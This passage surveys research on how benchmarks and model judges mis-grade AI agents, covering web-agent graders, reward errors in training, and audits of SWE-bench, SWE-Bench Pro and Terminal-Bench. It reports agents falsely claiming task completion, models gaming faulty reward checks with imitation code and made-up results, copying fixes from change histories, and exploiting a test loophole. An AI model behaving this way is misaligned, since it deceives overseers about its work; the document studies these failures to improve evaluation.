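*AgentRewardBench* probably understates the recall of the rules, because some of its human labels seem to be too generous. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert re-graded 30 high-quality runs that the original annotators had passed, and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

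If a labelled success was really a failure, a rule that rejected it was right. Suppose 27 of every 100 labelled successes are wrong and the rules rejected all 27. The rules would then have accepted 56 of the 73 real successes, a recall of 77%. If they accepted some of the 27, their recall would be lower than that and their precision would be lower than reported. The true error rate is uncertain, because a sample of 30 is compatible with anything from about 14% to 44%, and the expert didn't sample from all the labelled successes. The 55.9% figure is therefore good evidence that the rules rejected many real successes, but not a precise estimate of how many.

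### Reviewing only the failures

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of error with a much newer model. Gan and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 on all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena, in four settings. The settings limited the agent to 15 or 25 actions, with or without written guidance on how to do similar tasks. In every setting, the agent kept a structured memory of what its actions had achieved.

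Reviewers then went through the runs that the official check had failed. They changed a verdict only if the saved pages or the agent's reply showed that the task was done. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra words, and a different order where the task didn't ask for one. They didn't accept the agent's own notes as proof. In the best setting, the agent had claimed 100% completion in its notes in seven of the 102 runs that still failed after review.

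| Setting | Official successes | After review | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 15 actions, with guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 actions | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 actions, with guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The review changed 47 runs from failure to success, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting. By these figures, the official check had accepted at most 75% to 84% of the successful runs in each setting. In one type of run that the reviewers changed to a success, the agent did the work but ended the run incorrectly. For example, an agent asked for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step. It then made several invalid attempts to finish before a valid one, and the software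 recorded an error. The reviewers left a sales-report task as a failure because the agent entered the right dates but never ran the report.

The corrections also affect comparisons between settings. According to the official scores, guidance made no difference with a limit of 15 actions and added eight successes with a limit of 25. After review, it added three successes with 15 actions and six with 25. Without guidance, the agent officially had six fewer successes with 25 actions than with 15, but only one fewer after review. Gan and colleagues ran each task once per setting, and the corrected effects of guidance were well within the range of chance. The audit therefore shows how much a check can shift a comparison, but gives little evidence about whether the guidance works.

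Because the reviewers looked only at runs scored as failures, their corrections could only raise the score. *AgentRewardBench* found that 79.0% of the WebArena runs that the rules accepted were real successes. At that rate, about 11 of the 51 runs accepted in the best setting here would be failures, and the true number of successes would be 52, almost exactly the official figure. This is only an illustration, because the agents and tasks differ, but it shows why the audit can't establish that the official scores were too low overall. To find out, someone would have to review the 51 accepted runs too.

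### The same runs with a different lead

Benchmark users often care more about the difference between two agents' scores than about either score. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined this difference on 300 *AgentRewardBench* tasks that both the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL agents had attempted. Claude led by 10.67 percentage points according to the human labels, but by only 0.67 according to the benchmarks' own rewards. A team that relied on those rewards would have concluded that the two agents were about equally good.

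The lead a model judge gives one agent over another can depend on what the judge is told to decide. Wang, Xue and colleagues gave a model called Astra the same records under two instructions. When told to decide whether the agent had probably completed the task, Astra passed 26.67% of Claude's runs and 18.33% of Qwen's, a lead of 8.33 points. When told to decide whether the record contained enough evidence to say so, it passed 14.50% and 13.17%, a lead of 1.33 points. The lead also shrank in four other combinations of judge and screenshots, but only by 1.2 to 3.7 points, and in two of those the change could be due to chance.

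The researchers then allowed a third verdict, "unresolved", for records that don't settle the question:

| Agent | Supported success | Supported failure | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 62.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.0% | 74.3% | 12.7% |

The two agents had almost the same rate of proven success, but Qwen had many more proven failures. A pass-or-fail score hides this difference because it counts unresolved runs as failures. Rule-based checks also count a run as failed whenever the evidence of success is somewhere the checks don't cover.

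Often the record lacks one connection needed to grade the run. In a VisualWebArena task, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a grid. Claude did so, while Qwen opened the second product in the first row. Astra passed both runs under the first instruction and neither under the second, so the two agents tied each time. After the researchers added saved layout data linking positions to products, Astra passed only Claude's run under both instructions.

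Missing evidence can also make one agent score higher than another. Another task asked for a "Development Laptop (PC)", and the order confirmation named a Dell XPS 13. Under the first instruction, Astra passed only Claude because it judged that Qwen had bought the wrong product. The shop's product page showed that both names referred to the same laptop, and Astra passed both agents when given that page.

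### Estimating a lead from 50 pairs

Correcting these errors separately for each agent, using a sample of labelled runs, can make the comparison between agents less accurate. In one test, Wang, Xue and colleagues took the benchmarks' rewards as the truth when correcting Astra's scores. Before the correction, Astra's scores were 6.50 points too low for Qwen and 5.83 too low for Claude, so the difference between the two agents was off by only 0.67 points. Afterwards, the scores were 1.52 points too low for Qwen and 5.37 too high for Claude. Both scores were more accurate, but the difference between them was now off by 6.89 points.

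They recommend estimating the lead directly. People label both agents' runs on a random sample of 50 tasks, and a model judge scores both agents on all 300. Then:

estimated lead = human lead in sample + b × (judge's lead on all tasks − judge's lead in sample)

Suppose human grades show a 16-point lead in the sample, while the judge's grades show a 12-point lead in the sample and an 8-point lead overall. The judge's grades suggest that the sample's tasks happen to favour the leader. If b is 0.7, the estimate becomes 16 + 0.7 × (8 − 12) = 13.2 points. The value of b comes from a regression on the 50 labelled pairs, and it is larger when the judge's verdicts better predict the human ones. If the judge always overstates the lead by the same amount, this doesn't change the estimate, because that amount cancels in the subtraction.

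The researchers tested the method by drawing many samples of 50 from the 300 tasks, whose human labels they already had. Compared with using the 50 labelled pairs alone, it reduced the mean squared error by 16.9% to 36.9%, depending on the judge and instruction, which is roughly the gain from labelling 8 to 22 more pairs. The estimate was precise enough to identify the leader in about 48% to 62% of samples, compared with 41% for the labelled pairs alone. Even with the judge's help, 50 pairs (100 runs for people to read) are often too few to confirm a lead of more than ten points. The formula doesn't require a model judge, so a team could also use the verdicts of a rule-based check, if those correlate with the human labels.

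### Are model judges better?

Lù and colleagues also tested 12 model judges on their labelled runs. The judges recognised more of the successes than the rules did, with recall between 71.5% and 89.8%, but none reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. The GPT-4o judge in the table above overstated every agent's success on WebArena. It also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on both WebArena and WorkArena++, the same error the rules made.

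The study describes four typical mistakes by GPT-4o judges:

- **Believing the agent's account of the screen.** An agent opened the wrong product in a grid but wrote that it was the one in the second row and second column. The judge repeated this.
- **Believing the agent's claim of success.** An agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and stated that it had succeeded. The judge passed the run.
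- **Missing part of the instruction.** The user wanted the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.
- **Misunderstanding an action.** An agent found the travel time that the user wanted, but then reported the task as impossible instead of giving the answer. The judge overlooked this.

Simple rules would catch the last two. The shop's database would contain no order for the cereal, and a string comparison would find no travel time in the reply. The judges were even worse at spotting side effects. Only about 7% of the side effects reported by a GPT-4o mini judge were real.

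### Judges for live websites

Live websites often provide no database to inspect, and written answers go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that 47% of 650 tasks from an older dataset, Mind2Web, were no longer valid or had outdated reference paths. They built a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had people grade every run by six agents. At least two annotators labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements.

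OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Developers had reported scores close to 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark with a model judge. Part of the difference is that WebVoyager's tasks are easier. A simple agent that ran a Google search and clicked on a result solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample but only 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. WebVoyager's judge also used the agents' final replies and often treated false claims in them as true.

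Xue and colleagues designed a judge called WebJudge. It first lists the requirements in the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps only the important ones. Finally, it decides from these screenshots and the list of actions whether the agent met every requirement. It doesn't read the agent's final reply. With the model o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and the agent success rates it calculated differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. Earlier judging methods agreed with people on 67% to 80% of runs. Some of them looked only at the last screenshot and missed what happened before it, while others sent the model more screenshots than it could handle.

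WebJudge also broke the 70% barrier on *AgentRewardBench*. The last column shows how far each grader's success rates were from the experts', on average:

| Grader | Precision | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 9.8 points |
| Best judge in the original study | 69.8% | 8.1 points |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% | 5.9 points |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 10.5 points |

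WebJudge with o4-mini was almost as precise as the rules, but it rejected so many good runs that its success rates were slightly less accurate. With GPT-4o, WebJudge was wrong more often about the runs it passed, but its success rates were more accurate because the number of bad runs it passed was closer to the number of good runs it rejected.

### Stronger judges in 2026

The best models of 2026 judge written answers accurately. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave several models 350 pairs of answers from a test called JudgeBench and had them choose the better answer in each pair. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 94.7% of the time, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 was right only 70.1% of the time. GPT-5.6 improved from 84.4% to 93.1% when it could reason before deciding. Choosing between two written answers is a different task from checking an agent's run, so these figures don't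 show how well the models would grade agents.

The model behind a judge can also determine which way it errs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six judging methods with five models on 931 human-labelled runs by phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and a simple method that showed the model up to 48 screenshots did about as well as the best elaborate one. The researchers then looked at runs that at least four of five methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were wrongly rejected, often because the judge relied too much on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were wrongly accepted, often because the judge ignored a condition such as "nearest" in a request for a car park.

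Better evidence also helps a judge match people's grades. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the requests that the agent's browser had sent to the website, which show exactly which search terms and filters the agent used. This judge matched people's grades on 91.2% of runs, compared with 81.0% for WebJudge using the same model. Those figures are weaker evidence than they would be if the agents had not mostly failed. People passed an average of 22% of the five agents' runs on the basic tasks and 30% on tasks with an instruction manual, so a judge that failed every run would have matched their grades 70% to 78% of the time. The judge's 97.0% agreement on Online-Mind2Web is stronger evidence, since failing every run there would give about 70%.

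*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports the highest precision, for a model judge that selects training data for desktop agents. Annotators who hadn't seen the judge's scores confirmed 475 of 480 accepted runs as full successes, a precision of 99.0%, and rated the other five as partial successes. They also found 25 full successes among 480 rejected runs, so 5.2% of the rejections were wrong.

Other studies compare rules and judges on the same runs, and neither is always more accurate. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hand-coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 desktop tasks, while a model judge matched it on 95. The checks could read an application's exact state, but the judge had only what was visible, which might be a few lines of a terminal window. Rules aren't always this accurate. In *ScaleCUA* (2026), experts reviewed 160 runs scored by automatically generated checks and agreed with 82.5%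 of the verdicts.

*Back to Basics* (2026) suggests using both rules and a judge. In the study, a person reviewed 60 web-agent runs that only one of the two graders had passed. The person agreed with the judge on 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge had passed, and with the rules on 19 of the 24 that only the rules had passed. Across all 60 runs, the judge's verdict matched the person's 39 times and the rules' verdict matched 21 times. Passing a run whenever either grader passed it would have matched 53 times. This policy works well when the graders' errors are mostly false rejections, as they were here. If the judge often passed failed runs, the policy would pass all of those too.

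### When the score is a training reward

Developers also use these checks to train agents by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, the check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the training software makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If two of four attempts are correct but the check rejects one of them, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so training discourages the rejected correct attempt as much as the two wrong ones. If the check rejects both correct attempts, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

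*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors, mostly on mathematics and code. Random errors multiply the average training signal by r − f, just as they multiply the gap between two agents' scores. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when r − f is positive, the errors usually only slow training. At zero the model stops improving, and below zero it gets worse.

But a check that demands an exact format makes systematic errors, which a model can learn to avoid. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals with deliberately faulty checks. One check rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical notation. The models first learned to stop using that notation, then improved at the arithmetic and ended up about as good as models trained with a perfect check. Gupta and Joshi report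 that a model learned to answer in Chinese when a check rejected correct answers in English.

False acceptances did more harm in the same experiments. With a perfect check, a model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the check also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, because the model could earn the reward without getting the sum right. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Because training made the rewarded word more common, the damage didn't depend on how often the check was wrong at the start.

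False rejections still make training less effective. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by an answer-matching check were correct. Fixing such errors during training raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. One fix keeps the rule and has a small model recheck the responses the rule rejects, which added only 6% to the time per training step.

It's less clear how to weigh the two errors when neither is easy to exploit. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best reward during training on code was 0.896 with 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, and 0.878 with the rates reversed. Both are close to the 0.892 reached with 5% of each. These runs used a single random seed and, according to the paper, don't show that either kind of error is generally preferable.

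Wang, Gu and colleagues had run an experiment that trained agents on long tasks with imperfect checks, though Gupta and Joshi found no such experiments. It used AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with four sources of reward. The first three columns show how well each source matched human labels on a set of AndroidWorld runs, and the last shows the trained agent's best success rate on the easy tasks.

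| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rules | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% |

The rules produced the best agent even though they rejected more good runs than two of the judges. The GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL judges were equally accurate, and the one with fewer false acceptances produced a slightly better agent. The difference between those two agents disappears on the full set of tasks if we compare their final versions instead of their best ones.

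The comparison also favours the rules, because the researchers used the same built-in rules to measure success after training. An agent trained on those rules could learn habits they reward, such as a particular way of saving a file, and get credit for them in the final test. People would need to grade the trained agents' runs to show how much of the nine-point lead over the GPT-5-mini judge is real.

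## Audits of coding benchmarks

An audit of a coding benchmark examines the task, while re-grading checks whether a particular run was scored correctly. Software engineers read the description that the agent receives, the tests it never sees, and the reference fix that the project's developers wrote. They then assess whether a correct solution to the described problem could fail the tests.

In scikit-learn-14520, a task from the original SWE-bench, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the developers chose after a discussion the agent can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses this task to explain why the company had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks.

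Three developers rated each task's description and tests from 0 to 3, and a single rating of 2 or 3 removed the task. They flagged tests that might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3%. The screening removed 68.3% of tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

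These rates depend heavily on how the ratings are combined. If the three developers judged independently and each flagged the tests in 27% of tasks, at least one of them would flag the tests in 61% of tasks. OpenAI accepted that its rule would discard some good tasks because it wanted high confidence in the ones it kept.

### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

Many of the tasks kept in SWE-bench Verified were also flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

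| Main flaw | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

A narrow test enforces an implementation detail that the description leaves open. In pylint-4551, a user wants the types that programmers have declared to appear in the diagrams that a tool draws of their code. The developers' test file imports `get_annotation`, a new function in their solution whose name the description never mentions. An agent that puts the same logic somewhere else fails before any test of its diagrams can run.

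A wide test checks for behaviour that the description doesn't ask for. The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations like xⁿ = a in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by p matters. The description reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. But the developers fixed three problems in the same code change, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

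The engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the reviewers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks are flawed. This lower bound assumes that the other 362 have no flaws. The true share is probably higher, since o3 could have passed some narrow tests by choosing the expected name or remembering it.

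If those 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so flawed tasks could account for most of the remaining failures.

The audit also shows that reviewers can easily miss such flaws. All three developers who screened pylint-4551 in 2024 must have rated its tests 0 or 1, because a single higher rating would have removed the task.

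### When a model remembers the fix

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. SWE-bench's tasks come from public software projects, so a model may have been trained on the original fix or the release notes.

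A good test can pass both a model that remembers the original fix and one that works out its own, but a narrow test is likely to pass only the first. Suppose two agents can write a working fix for every task, but one also remembers the expected names in 31 tasks with narrow tests. That agent would score 6.2 percentage points higher, although both write equally good code. The check can therefore rank agents in the wrong order because its recall differs between them.

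However, a model could pass a narrow test without remembering the fix, by guessing a natural function name such as `get_annotation`. To test for memory directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some fixes or descriptions word for word. Gemini, for instance, recalled a new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged. GPT-5 could see the reference fix while asking questions, so for the strongest cases a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

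*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimates how common such memories are. Researchers gave each model a task's identifier and a few pieces of its description, but no access to the code. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and could recall the concrete fix or details of the tests for more than 18%. The second figure matters more here, because remembering which file the developers changed isn't enough to pass a test that requires a name the task doesn't state.

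### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. The next day, a LessWrong post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. For example, one task is to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

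The post also describes a test that requires a wrong answer. Developers of the flipt project added an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of". They corrected it later, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the correction. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false. An agent that implements the operator correctly therefore fails.

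SWE-Bench Pro's designers tried to prevent narrow tests by adding a list of requirements, including details of the reference solution, to each description. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, these lists often contain details that no test checks. An agent can ignore such a requirement and still pass, which is the reverse of the problem in pylint-4551.

OpenAI's own audit followed five months after its recommendation, in July 2026 according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automatic filter used the descriptions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as potentially broken. Two separate reviews then examined those tasks. In one, AI agents ran tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from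 the description, tests and reference fix before seeing the automatic analysis.

| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 286 | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, then a researcher | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed broken ones. They are most likely to have missed tasks with weak tests, which cause fewer failures for the filter to detect. The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers chose them as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

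The audit renamed the two main flaws, calling narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second change moves the blame from the test to the description. In sympy-18199, either could be called faulty, because the problem is the mismatch between them.

Models can still pass tasks counted as broken. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks was 80.3%, so if 34.1% of tasks are broken, that model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Weak tests, which let incomplete solutions through, explain at most 9.4 of those points. The other five points or more must come from tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. The model may have guessed what those tests required, remembered it, or found it in the project's files. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test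 is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

### Datacurve's error rates

To measure how often agents lose or gain marks unfairly, auditors have to judge the agents' code as well as the tasks, because a flawed task doesn't affect every agent's score. A narrow test, for example, doesn't lower the score of an agent that couldn't solve the problem anyway, or of one that happens to use the expected name.

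Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro and a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on each task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each attempt really solved the problem.

| Benchmark | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
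|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

If these rates applied to every agent, SWE-Bench Pro would understate the ability of any agent that truly solves more than about 26% of its tasks. An agent that solved 60% would score 49%, and one that solved every task would score 76%. But the best model has scored 80.3%, so the rates can't hold for all models on the full set of tasks.

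One likely reason is the small number of tasks. The same tests grade all 30 attempts at a task, so the 900 attempts provide much less information than single attempts at 900 separate tasks would. For example, if seven of the 30 tasks caused all the false rejections, the share of such tasks in the whole benchmark could plausibly be from 10% to 42%. Stronger models may also be better at guessing or remembering what the tests require.

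The judge could have made mistakes too. It almost always agreed with DeepSWE's tests, which suggests that it wasn't simply erratic, but it may have been too lenient with solutions when a SWE-Bench Pro description was vague.

### Wrong code that passes

The SWE-bench Verified audit started from failures, which suited it to finding tests that reject good work. Other researchers start from patches (sets of code changes) that passed and look for wrong ones. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an early manual review of 251 patches from one GPT-4 agent, in which 12.75% had passed despite being incorrect.

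Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that SWE-bench can accept patches that fail a project's other tests, because it runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original fix. The researchers ran all of the projects' available tests on 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

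PatchDiff uses a language model to write tests that pass with the reference fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, creating a point in a certain mode caused a false error about imaginary coordinates. An agent removed the error by switching off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, and the official tests passed. PatchDiff's test created a point that did have an imaginary coordinate, and the agent's version wrongly accepted it.

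PatchDiff found behavioural differences in 260 of the 877 patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. From the 22, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about six percentage points. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

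*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench. One task requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data, but the original test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values. A patch from an IBM agent stopped with an error when the new test removed values from x alone. The researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests on those tasks were wrong.

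They found another 79 wrong patches by repairing the software that reads the test results. When the record of a Django test ran over two lines, for instance, the software treated a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Together, the new tests and this repair changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents. Amazon's agent had led devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, but after the corrections they tied at 53.6%.

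The successor to this work is far more aggressive. In Yu, Cao and colleagues' *SWE-ABS* (2026), GPT-5 first writes tests for the parts of the code that the reference fix affects. It then writes patches that are deliberately wrong but pass the existing tests, and adds new tests to catch them. The researchers applied both sets of tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents:

| | *UTBoost* tests | *SWE-ABS* tests |
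|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one newly rejected patch | 10 of 500 | 251 of 500 |
| Patches rejected | 105 (1.0%) | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Average fall in score | 0.7 points | 14.6 points |
| Agents that changed rank | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Correlation between old and new ranks | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The number of rank changes can overstate how much the order changed. The agents' scores were so close together that even a fall of 0.7 points moved 24 agents. Judging by the correlation, the *UTBoost* tests barely changed the overall order, while the *SWE-ABS* tests changed it noticeably. The leading agent, TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

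Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

### What does the description imply?

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that adding tests can only lower the score of a fixed set of patches. A lower score is therefore no evidence that the new tests are more accurate. The new tests may themselves be too narrow. The *SWE-ABS* researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found this problem in 53. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Leaving the 53 tasks out instead gives 1,683 rejected patches and an average fall of 11.2 points, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the corrections.

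The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. Nearly half contained faulty logic, and 35% were incomplete. But whether a patch is incomplete depends on what the task required, which is debatable in their main example. A Django task asks for a change in how the software passes a password to a database program. The reference fix converts the password to text first, but patches from 25 agents don't. Those patches work when the password is already text, but fail the new test, which uses a number.

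A strict reviewer would count the 25 patches as false acceptances, because a competent programmer should handle numeric passwords when the command involved accepts only text. A more lenient reviewer would accept the patches as correct and call the new test too wide, because the description, at least as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, never mentions numeric passwords.

Giving reviewers the project's code can settle some of these disputes. OpenAI gave its investigator agents this access so they could tell which descriptions were clear from the surrounding code and which lacked information. But programmers also disagree about finished code. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%).

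Tests seem harder for model reviewers to judge than task descriptions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that, across 110 tasks, one automatic auditor agreed with the majority of human reviewers 87.3% of the time on whether the description was clear, but only 68.5% of the time on the tests.

The strongest evidence from an audit is a specific counterexample, such as a correct patch that fails the tests or a wrong one that passes. Anyone can run the code and check it against the task description. Overall error rates are weaker evidence because they depend on which tasks the auditors chose and how much they expected a programmer to infer.

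The audits also can't simply be combined into a corrected score. The *SWE-ABS* tests reduce TRAE's result to 62.2%. But TRAE officially failed 106 tasks, and up to 82 of those failures could be on tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed. If TRAE had solved all 82 correctly, its true score would be 78.6%, almost the same as the official one. The real figure is probably in between. OpenAI published its reviewers' ratings for every task in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it released no task-by-task labels for either of the 2026 audits. Outsiders therefore can't check which of TRAE's failures were on flawed tasks.

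## What happened to scores when faulty checks were repaired

An audit can identify a faulty task without showing how much the fault lowered each agent's score. To measure that, researchers correct the task or its check, score agents on both versions and compare the results.

If only the check has changed, evaluators can apply the new one to saved runs. If the instruction or the environment has changed too, the agents have to attempt the task again, because an agent told which credit card to charge may act differently from one that has to guess. Scores from new runs also vary by chance.

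Some researchers delete faulty tasks instead of repairing them, which can produce a different score. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 80 sound tasks and 2 of 20 faulty ones, a score of 62%. Deleting the faulty tasks raises its score to 75%. Repairing them also raises it to 75% if the agent can do 15 of the 20, but only to 65% if they are hard and it can do five.

A rise in scores doesn't prove that a repair was right, because a check that passed every run would raise them even more. Some repairs lower scores. Zhu and colleagues found that the search for the word `SLEEP` in CVE-Bench, the hacking benchmark, had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. Another test asked agents to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. Preventing this lowered success rates by 10%.

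### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. Before release, its makers tested them with human review, audits by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents compared these reports with the task files and saved runs, then proposed repairs for the maintainers to review. The resulting version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, changes 28 tasks.

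In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a web page. In eight, the limits on time, memory or processing power were too tight. Some tasks had more than one of these faults.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Each agent was a model paired with a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools). The table shows the five tasks whose pass rates rose most and two whose pass rates fell.

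| Task | Parts repaired | Pass rate, 2.0 | Pass rate, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | Instruction, environment, tests, resource limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `polyglot-rust-c` | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| `sam-cell-seg` | Instruction, tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| `torch-tensor-parallelism` | Instruction, memory limit | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| `query-optimize` | Instruction, time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
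| `overfull-hbox` | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The two "polyglot" tasks, which ask for code that works in two programming languages, give the clearest evidence that repairing checks raised scores. Only their tests changed, so the new tests must account for nearly all of the rise. In the other three tasks with large gains, agents also received different instructions, and in two of those three they had more resources.

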